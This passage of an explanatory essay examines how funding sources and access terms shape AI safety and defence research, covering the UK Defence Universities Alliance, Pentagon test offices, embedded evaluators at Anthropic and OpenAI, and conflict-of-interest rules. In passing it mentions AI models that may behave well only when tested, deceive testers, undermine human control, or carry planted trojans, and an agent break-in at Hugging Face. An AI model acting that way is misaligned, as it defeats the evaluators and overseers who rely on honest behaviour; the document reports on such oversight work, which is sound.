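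The alliance has no money to give, so it cannot yet have made anyone dependent on its funding. The prediction about redirected research has better support, since members have promised to expand defence work. But that expansion need not shrink other fields. If the ministry pays for new posts, a university can add engineers and keep all its climate scientists. The campaigners will be right if the growth comes out of a fixed budget, and the plan to change UKRI's priorities makes that more likely. In October, Demilitarise Education's *Defence Universities Alliance* restated the group's case, putting more weight on universities' "alignment" with the ministry than on funding.

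Meghan Udale, a doctoral student at Newcastle, a member university, wrote the commentary *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?* for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, though the views are her own. She accepts that Britain needs closer ties between universities and defence, but thinks the alliance could impinge on academic freedom if it is badly run. She also fears that large contractors will capture publicly funded inventions and talent. She recommends clear governance and a transparent ethical review process.

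Udale does not specify what the reviewers would examine or whether they could stop a project. UCL says its ethical review will continue to apply to individual proposals. This review helps with a harmful project, but a university can approve every proposal on its merits and still have far more defence research after ten years than its staff would have chosen. A review of the whole alliance would have to look at the balance between subjects, and the members would need to publish figures on that balance.

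Tom Smith, another guest commentator, argues in RUSI's *Britain’s Defence Industrial Strategy Has a University-Shaped Gap* that universities must do more than supply graduates and research, and become part of the machinery of defence industrial policy.

### What has changed so far

The clearest change at a member university is in Swansea's ethical careers policy. Days after joining the alliance, Swansea dropped a pledge not to design marketing campaigns for jobs that contribute to the harms of the fossil fuel, mining, arms and tobacco industries. It also stopped excluding oil and gas companies from careers fairs, according to The Ecologist's *Students horrified by uni oil and arms collab*. The timing suggests that joining the alliance played a part, since the pledge on arms jobs was hard to reconcile with the alliance's charter. But the charter does not require members to welcome oil companies,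 which suggests that Swansea had wider reasons. The university said it was committed to impartial careers support and did not say that the alliance had caused the change.

The alliance also affected the competition for teaching money before it had any members. The Office for Students marked bids partly on how well they matched the alliance's objectives. Wonkhe's *OfS offers funding to support defence related skills provision* pointed out that these objectives were unpublished and that bidders had to request them by email. The Ministry of Defence later confirmed that a letter of intent to join the alliance had helped bidders in the competition.

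There is no comparable evidence about research. No member appears to have announced that it has started, dropped or altered a research project because of the alliance. Salmon suggests that foreign universities, particularly in China, may become more reluctant to work with members, but that is also a prediction.

### AI safety groups at member universities

Several members do AI safety research. York, for instance, has a centre that studies how to show that autonomous systems are safe. The charter does not mention AI and places no obligation on any research group. A professor at York can refuse to work with the ministry, and the university could still meet its commitments through other departments.

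A researcher may have less control over how her university describes her work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford joins new Defence Universities Alliance* includes "AI assurance" in its list of research that contributes to national resilience. The ministry also let applicants count grants from civilian funders as evidence if the research was tied to defence or national security. Michigan's psychologists had to present their own projects as military research, but a university in the alliance has a reason to describe its researchers' work that way itself. A foreign regulator could then ask a researcher who has never taken defence money about her links to the British armed forces.

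### Grants from the AI Security Institute

British academics who study AI safety have another government funder, the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the science department, not the defence ministry, and tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its grants pay for specific projects, whereas the alliance asks a whole university to support general aims.

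The AI Security Institute's largest scheme for outside researchers is the Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that the first round supported teams in eight countries, with an average of £450,000 per team. The institute can also give teams computing power and help from its own alignment researchers. Non-profit organisations registered abroad may apply, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Participation is therefore much more open than in AI Forge.

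A smaller programme made 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on the risks of using AI across society, such as in health care and energy. In this programme, the AI Security Institute shared control over the choice of projects. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. The institute made the final selection, so it could still reject projects it disliked.

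Researchers funded by the AI Security Institute do not have complete freedom to choose their questions. Under its grant guidance, shortlisted applicants can refine their proposals with its staff, and winners must report against performance measures and attend regular progress meetings. Applicants may get useful advice from staff, but they also learn what the funder would like to hear. The detailed conditions are in a grant agreement, which researchers should check for any right the institute has to review their papers, because even a civilian sponsor may restrict publication.

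The Alignment Project also takes money from AI companies. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, equal to a fifth of the first round, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese argues that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A sceptic could reply that a team is less independent when the models' developer helps fund it.

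In one of the funded projects, researchers at a German institute have a two-year grant to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). If they found that a model from OpenAI or Anthropic behaved well only during tests, it would cast doubt on safety results that the project's own funders had published.

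## Testing AI for a customer: university-run defence laboratories and outside assessors

Researchers can rarely test the most important AI systems without the owner's help. An army is unlikely to give its targeting software to a university department, and AI companies keep their newest models private. Testers who work for the owner or the intended user can get access, but they usually have to accept some control over what they publish. Two university-run laboratories have tested systems for the Pentagon on such terms for decades: Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). In 2026 a few outside evaluators obtained deep access to AI companies, and the terms of that access are much easier to examine than the laboratories'.

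### Two laboratories that work for the Pentagon

The Pentagon set up the SEI in 1984 to improve the software it depends on, and it still pays for most of the institute's work. In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office opened the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Like DARPA's XAI programme, CaTE aims to help people rely on a system only as much as its performance justifies. In the truck study, the professor could measure how often the Army's model mistakes civilian trucks for military ones, and CaTE's researchers could also measure how often soldiers notice the mistakes.

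In 2025 CaTE published a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons. SEI staff have also worked with the Army on MLTE, free software that helps a team agree on what a machine-learning model must do and then collect evidence that it does. Both provide methods, so a foreign researcher can use them on her own models, but she can't learn from them how well any American weapon performs.

The Navy is APL's main sponsor, but the laboratory also works for other military bodies and NASA. In August 2020 it ran DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning agent then beat a human pilot 5–0. DARPA broadcast the contest, so anyone could see the result and its main weakness. The simulation gave the agent perfect information about its opponent's position. APL also worked on testing for IARPA's TrojAI programme and released its software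 for planting trojans in practice models.

The laboratories therefore publish a good deal, but their sponsors make the final decision about releasing much of it. The responsible defence office chooses a distribution statement for each technical document written for the Pentagon. Statement A allows anyone to read the document, while other statements limit it to government agencies, to the Pentagon and its contractors, or to readers the office names. The SEI's public reports carry Statement A. A reader can't tell how many other reports carry a different statement, so she faces the same problem as in the example of the six published passes and four withheld failures.

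Both universities keep this work apart from ordinary teaching and research. Carnegie Mellon lets the SEI accept restrictions that it does not allow in its academic departments, and Johns Hopkins does its classified research at APL, which has its own site between Baltimore and Washington. Most of the laboratories' staff are not professors. The separation keeps doctoral students' theses from becoming secret, but it does not make the laboratories' own results more credible.

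There is still good reason to believe a laboratory that works for the buyer. If an AI system fails in battle, the Pentagon's soldiers suffer, so the Pentagon should want to find the system's faults beforehand. A company testing its own product has a weaker incentive to look for them. But interests within the Pentagon differ. The officer who commissions a test may run the programme that built the system, and a bad result could end that programme and damage his career.

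### The Pentagon cuts its own test office

In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to deal with that conflict. The office is part of the Pentagon but separate from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The services carry out realistic tests of their own systems, while the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports its own conclusions to the defence secretary and Congress. By law, it can see any Pentagon record it needs for this work.

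On 28 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and cut its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. A second review after the services' own testing takes time, so an army that wants new technology quickly has some reason to trim it. But the services' testers belong to the same organisations that want the equipment.

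Hegseth left the office's legal duties in place, and it still reports to Congress, but it has fewer people to do the work. The office oversaw more than 200 programmes, so each employee now covers at least four on average, up from about two. Staff have less time to question a test plan or to notice that a service has left out the hardest conditions. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and it has since lost half the people who could check whether the services follow it.

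Nobody appears to have shown that a faulty AI system reached soldiers because of the cuts, and such a case could take years to discover. The SEI and APL can supply some of the missing expertise, but they cannot replace the office. A contracted laboratory sees the records its sponsor provides and answers the questions its sponsor asks, and it has no duty comparable to the office's to report its findings to Congress.

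### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies face a similar conflict when they judge the risks of their own models. They have used outside testers for several years, and OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4. Those testers usually examined a model from the outside, but newer arrangements let them see some of what happens inside the company.

METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, has gone furthest in gaining access to a developer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

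Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

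METR published its first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so the assessment was not a test of those narrow categories. The work had begun on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower terms.

The assessment asked how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,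 2026) notes that even this team lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help rival developers move faster.

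METR handled the redactions well. It stated at the top of the report that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't examine it. Because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, they have to trust METR's judgement about what it meant as well as its honesty in reporting it.

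### What the access made possible

Access did let METR correct a public statement by Anthropic. In August the company published a risk report saying that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders could not have found this from the public report alone.

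The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR describes every redaction important to this review.

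METR had published an even less welcome finding in May. METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence supported it. When Anthropic planned changes to its report, METR wrote an updated review but told readers to rely on the original, which it kept online. Otherwise a company could get rid of criticism by correcting its report before the public saw either document.

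METR's published work has been candid, so the case against it is mostly about its position. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has given METR. The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

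In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. So METR's candour shows what METR was willing to publish while it had access, but not how Anthropic would react to a report that threatened a major product. The November finding was less of a threat than it looks, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for the industry to slow down, and the company says it broadly agrees with METR.

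### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

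Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. It pays for computing but does not pay Transluce a fee.

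Transluce controls the text of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more worrying because it covers all such results, whether or not they are sensitive. If an internal model deceives its testers and the released models do not, the public report will include only the reassuring results. OpenAI has to let Transluce give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see them, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

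Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control and whether the company's monitoring would catch them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

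That rule prevents an evaluator from publishing office rumours as fact. It also makes it harder for an employee to warn the public through Apollo, especially since Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company has not already approved. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

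METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work "seems a lot like" contract work, and he is right that a team whose main readers work for the developer has a different purpose from an auditor.

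Apollo has already used its right to discuss its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to reach a firm conclusion. If Apollo could not discuss its access, readers might take an inconclusive report as mild good news.

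### The terms side by side

The table compares the main arrangements. The METR column combines Anthropic's October terms with those of the November report where they differ.

| | SEI and APL | Pentagon test office | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Mostly the Pentagon | The Pentagon's budget, set by Congress | METR took no fee for the November report; Anthropic supplied model use | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing |
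| Access | What the sponsor provides for each project | Any relevant Pentagon record, by law | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to agreed models, records and staff |
| Right to publish | Often needs the sponsor's approval | Must report to Congress | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but Transluce may not report on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Sponsor can restrict a whole document | Secret and controlled material stays out of public reports | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in November | Confidential or non-public information |
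| Disclosure of redactions | No general right | Congress can see more than the public | METR can report and criticise them | Both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Power to end it | The Pentagon, by not renewing a contract | Congress, though the secretary can cut staff | Anthropic | Both pilots expire; OpenAI must agree to any extension |

The test office has the strongest right of access, and the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest right to complain in public. An evaluator with both rights would be in a much better position than any of these.

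### Why deeper access tends to mean less evidence in public

Anyone can test a public model and publish every result, because the tests reveal nothing that the model's owner could reasonably call secret. An evaluator who reads training records learns things that a competitor or an attacker could use, so the owner will show her the records only if it can keep them out of her report. Those records are often her best evidence, so she may have to leave out more of her argument as she gets more access.

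METR's own reports fit this pattern. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's deeper study of Anthropic's research later that year lost most of its best evidence to redactions. The subject also matters, because a company's research speed may be more commercially sensitive than a model's bad behaviour. A deep study of deception might therefore need fewer redactions.

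Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets other scientists reach their own view, and it exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company. It also lets rival developers copy safety methods that work. Anthropic made its redactions because rivals would learn too much, so a company may object to the openness that makes a safety report useful.

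Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. "This is a trade-off," White wrote, "and one that we continue to assess." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that keeping material from competitors does not require keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

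Byrne has the better argument, provided the committee can keep the report secure. A second qualified reader with no stake in the company could check METR's reasoning without publishing the data. Transluce's arrangement with the OpenAI Foundation committee is a weaker version of this kind of review. The Pentagon test office's reports to Congress are a stronger version because the law requires them.

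Other terms help without giving anyone more confidential data. Fixing the categories of sensitive information in advance stops an owner from claiming, after a bad result, that the evidence was sensitive. A ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable has a similar purpose, though an owner can often find another reason. The evaluator's right to report refused requests for access matters most when the result is reassuring, because readers can then see where the evaluator wasn't allowed to look. An owner's right to delay a report needs a deadline, because a warning about a model is much less useful after millions of people have started using the model.

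A university could ask a defence sponsor for several of these terms. If the Army would not let the professor publish its classifier's error rate, it might still let her say that she had measured it, that officials had removed it, and whether it supported her conclusion. The Army could also agree to send the full figure to the Pentagon's test office. A foreign regulator would still not know how often the model mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, but she would know that somebody outside the programme had the figure.

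## What conflict-of-interest rules catch and what they miss

Anthropic says the people who evaluate its models should hold no equity in the company. US universities apply a milder version of that idea to their own researchers through rules on conflicts of interest, meaning personal financial stakes that could bias a researcher's judgement. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that an honest researcher can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. The rules are most detailed in medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own products and the evidence about sponsors' influence is best.

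### The health department's rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services has a conflict-of-interest rule for research funded by its Public Health Service, including everything the National Institutes of Health funds. The rule's definitions, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018), cover anyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting a study, whatever their job title. They also include the holdings of that person's spouse and dependent children.

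Each of these investigators must tell her university about any "significant financial interest" connected with her work there. If a company is listed on a stock exchange, she must disclose her interest when her shares in it and what it paid her in the past 12 months total more than $5,000. If the company is private, she must disclose payments above $5,000 and any shares at all, presumably because a start-up's shares are hard to value. Income from patents and copyrights counts too, and she must report trips that a company pays for. Before the department revised the rule in 2011, the thresholds were $10,000 (Federal Register, 2011).

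The exemptions matter more for defence research. An investigator need not disclose her university salary, her share of royalties on patents the university owns, or income from mutual funds whose investments she doesn't control. Fees for lectures sponsored by a government agency and income from sitting on an agency's advisory committee or review panel are also exempt. A professor who earns $8,000 a year for sitting on a Pentagon advisory committee therefore doesn't have to disclose that income, but she would if a listed arms company paid her the same amount for the same advice.

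Investigators must disclose their interests by the time they apply for money, update the disclosure every year, and report a new interest within 30 days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest*, an official chosen by the university then decides whether the research could affect the investigator's interest or the company it is in. If so, the official decides whether the interest could "directly and significantly affect the design, conduct, or reporting" of the research. The investigator has a conflict only if the answer to both questions is yes, so someone with $50,000 of shares in an airline can study cancer drugs without one.

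When there is a conflict, the university must report it to the funder and write a plan to manage it before spending any of the grant. *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011), a parallel rule for contracts in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives examples of what such a plan might require. The mildest is to declare the conflict in papers and talks. The university can also appoint an independent monitor, change the study's design, take the investigator off part of the work or have her sell the shares that create the conflict. If the university discovers that she failed to disclose a conflict, it must review within 120 days whether the research was biased, and tell the funder if it finds bias.

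### The rules at NSF and the Pentagon

NSF, DARPA's partner in AI Forge, is more lenient than the health department. *Chapter IX* of its guide for grant holders lets investigators leave out shares worth up to $10,000 if they make up no more than 5% of the company. Investigators can separately leave out payments of up to $10,000 a year. So a professor who owns $9,000 of shares in a listed company and received $9,000 in consulting fees from it has nothing to disclose under NSF's rule, whereas the health department would count the combined $18,000.

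NSF also lets a university allow research to go ahead without conditions despite a conflict of interest. The university's reviewers must first decide that conditions would be ineffective or unfair, and that the benefits to science, technology transfer or public welfare outweigh the possible harm. The university must then inform NSF's lawyers. These rules may soon change, because NSF is preparing to replace the whole guide. Comments on its draft closed on 24 August (Neely, 2026, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*).

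The Pentagon has no department-wide conflict-of-interest policy for its grants. *Federal Research* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon write one, and it agreed. In August 2026, officials told GAO that a draft was awaiting final approval and that they expected to issue it by 31 January 2027. The Energy Department, which received the same recommendation, published its final rule in July 2026. GAO was investigating foreign influence on research, so the Pentagon's policy may focus more on foreign ties than on an investigator's shares in an American AI company.

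Many universities fill the gap by applying one policy to all research. When GAO surveyed universities for *University Research* (2003), 148 of the 171 that replied said that all their federally funded research came under policies consistent with the health department's standards or NSF's. Another 17 did not extend those standards to grants from other agencies. Universities still write policies this way. The University of South Alabama's *Sponsor-Specific Guidance*, for example, tells investigators to follow the university's policy "regardless of sponsor". A professor with Pentagon money is therefore probably subject to some rule, but how strict it is depends on her university.

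### Two professors

Suppose Professor Hall owns no shares and runs an AI safety project on a $1.5 million defence award, the most AI Forge offered in its first cycle. Professor Reyes has no defence money, but she owns $6,000 of shares in a listed company that makes one of the language models she tests for dangerous behaviour. The table shows what each would have to disclose if the rule applied to her project.

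| Rule | Hall: $1.5 million defence award, no shares | Reyes: $6,000 of shares in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | Nothing | The shares; an official then decides whether they create a conflict |
| NSF | Nothing | Nothing, unless she owns more than 5% of the company |
| Pentagon grants | No department-wide rule yet | No department-wide rule yet |
| A university policy for all sponsors | Nothing under either the health department's definitions or NSF's | Depends on whether the university chose a $5,000 or a $10,000 threshold |

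NSF's 5% test rarely matters for a holding this small, because $6,000 is more than 5% of a company only if the company is worth less than $120,000. If Reyes's company were private, the health department's rule would catch her even if she owned only one share.

No rule in the table covers Hall's case. The award goes to her university, and any of it paid to her is salary, which is exempt. The University of California asks investigators to disclose personal interests that the sponsored work could affect, and says explicitly that its policy is not aimed at their financial interests in a sponsor.

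The rules exclude research funding for sensible reasons. If it counted as a conflict, almost every scientist with a grant would have one, and readers would learn nothing from the label. The rules also exist mainly to protect the funder, by making sure that someone who spends public money has no private reason to distort the results, so DARPA doesn't need Hall to disclose an award it gave her.

A foreign regulator reading Hall's paper, by contrast, needs to know whether Hall had a reason to please DARPA. Hall's reason is much stronger than Reyes's reason to please the AI company. If a good report raised the company's share price by 10%, Reyes would gain $600. Hall's DARPA award pays her students, and her next award may depend on whether DARPA liked the results. Reyes could also remove her conflict in an afternoon by selling her shares, but Hall would have to give up the project.

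### What medicine shows about sponsors

The main evidence that sponsors matter concerns ties like Hall's, in which a sponsor pays for the study. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors.

Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and their overall conclusions were 1.34 times as likely to be favourable (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

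The reviewers also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies, though only six papers had looked at this. This is a reason to trust a sponsored paper's table of results more than its summary. The evidence on side effects is too limited to support the reviewers' description of the two groups' results as similar. Only four papers covered the question, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-sponsored studies might have been almost three times as likely to report favourable results on harm.

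The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias these checks can't detect. For instance, a company could compare its drug with a weak rival and run the trial perfectly. AI evaluation has the same weakness, since an evaluator who wanted a good result could deliberately choose tests as narrow as the ones behind TrojAI's perfect scores.

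The review is worded as if the money caused the favourable results, but it can't prove this, because companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work. Its searches ended in 2015, and Cochrane does not appear to have updated it. The journal version that Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues published in 2018 used the same searches.

Newer studies mostly point the same way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with at least some company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with a publicly available protocol, the plan that researchers write in advance, were favourable about as often as the rest, so openness did not remove the pattern. In nutrition, the 2026 review *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study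 Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reported that studies with meat-industry ties were 16 times more likely to reach conclusions favourable to meat. Few of the studies had such ties, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Studies do not always find a clear link between industry funding and favourable results. In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found positive main results in 47% of industry-funded trials and 37% of unfunded ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that the drugs seemed to work better when companies were not funding the research. One possible explanation is that a company wants accurate animal results before deciding whether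 to pay for expensive human trials.

The statin case may be a better guide to defence research than the Cochrane average, because the Pentagon uses the systems it buys and so has a similar reason to want the truth early. An officer who runs the programme being tested is an exception, so Hall's results would be easier to believe if her money came from an office with no stake in any particular system.

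### Company money in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known study of company influence on AI academics, argues that technology and tobacco companies both funded universities to improve their image, influence events and decisions there, steer scientists' research questions, and find academics who would take their side. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) summarises one of its findings, that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one. This finding doesn't measure the strength of those ties, since a small award ten years ago counts the same as a laboratory that depends on Google today.

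More recent work has found that academics often fail to disclose their ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* examined a 2024 article by 17 authors on how governments should use evidence in regulating AI. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI start-ups, held company positions that the article did not disclose. *Pitfalls* argues for faster regulation, so it is not a neutral source, but readers can check the affiliations themselves.

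*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers with technology-company funding regularly fail to disclose it, and that some academics with substantial funding from a company have edited or reviewed papers relevant to that company. In several cases, researchers named a company as their funder and then declared no competing interests. According to the paper, they probably thought the money was irrelevant to their choices. Hall might honestly do the same, since her university would have told her she had nothing to disclose.

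All these studies concern company money. They do not compare the findings of defence-funded AI research with those of other AI research, so they cannot show whether Hall's results are more likely than a colleague's to please the sponsor. To test this, researchers could take published defences against deceptive inputs that had been reported as sound, and compare how often outsiders broke those from DARPA-funded teams and those from teams with other funders. If the defence-funded work held up equally well, Hall would have a good answer to the regulator.

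Even that comparison would miss studies that nobody carried out. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble*, a 2026 paper, argues that projects are less likely to begin if they do not match funders' priorities. Disclosure forms would not help the regulator find these missing studies, because they only identify who paid for existing papers.

### When the university has the stake

The health department's rule relies on an official the university appoints, and GAO found that all five large research funders it examined leave universities to monitor financial conflicts. But the university may have a financial stake of its own. At 50% overhead, Hall's university keeps $500,000 of her award, and it could lose that income if the official took her off the project or told DARPA that her results were biased.

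An institutional conflict of interest is a stake held by a university or its leaders that could bias research done there. The federal rules on personal conflicts do not cover it. They apply to investigators and their families, and they exempt salary and royalties from the university, which are how an investigator usually benefits when the university makes money.

The University of Michigan would face a much larger conflict if it relied on rent from Los Alamos to repay the debt on their planned computing centre. Suppose a Michigan professor then found that an AI model developed at Los Alamos was unreliable. She might own no shares and receive no money from Los Alamos, so she would have nothing to disclose. The university's leaders would still have a strong reason to hope she was wrong, and they influence her promotion and laboratory space.

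In 2008 the Association of American Universities and the Association of American Medical Colleges urged universities to adopt policies on institutional conflicts of interest. Their guidance concentrated on research with human subjects, and the typical concern was a university that tested a drug on patients while owning part of the company that made it. Most defence partnerships fall outside the guidance because they involve contracts or rent instead of shares, and much AI research has no human subjects. The guidance would be more relevant if a university held shares in the maker of a military AI system and ran experiments on how far soldiers trusted the system.

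A university could keep the people who manage its money away from decisions about its research. The University of Michigan could let a committee with outside members handle complaints about research that involves Los Alamos National Laboratory. The university could also publish how much rent the laboratory pays. Neither step would remove the conflict of interest, but a regulator in another country could at least judge how large it was.

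### Foundation money as an alternative

A researcher who wants to avoid both defence and company money can apply to a private foundation. American academics who study war and nuclear weapons have done so for half a century. In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for university research on arms control and international security. Harvard received $3 million and Cornell $400,000.

Foundation money supported people who disagreed with the government. Cornell's Peace Studies Program had already published a study of civilian casualties in the US air war in Indochina. Opponents of the war had carried out the study using public sources, and US military academies later assigned it to students. Ford's grant helped the programme continue. From 1984 the MacArthur Foundation was the leading funder. In seven years its peace programme gave $133 million to 655 recipients, including physicists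 who combined research on nuclear policy with campaigning against nuclear weapons, which the Pentagon had little reason to fund.

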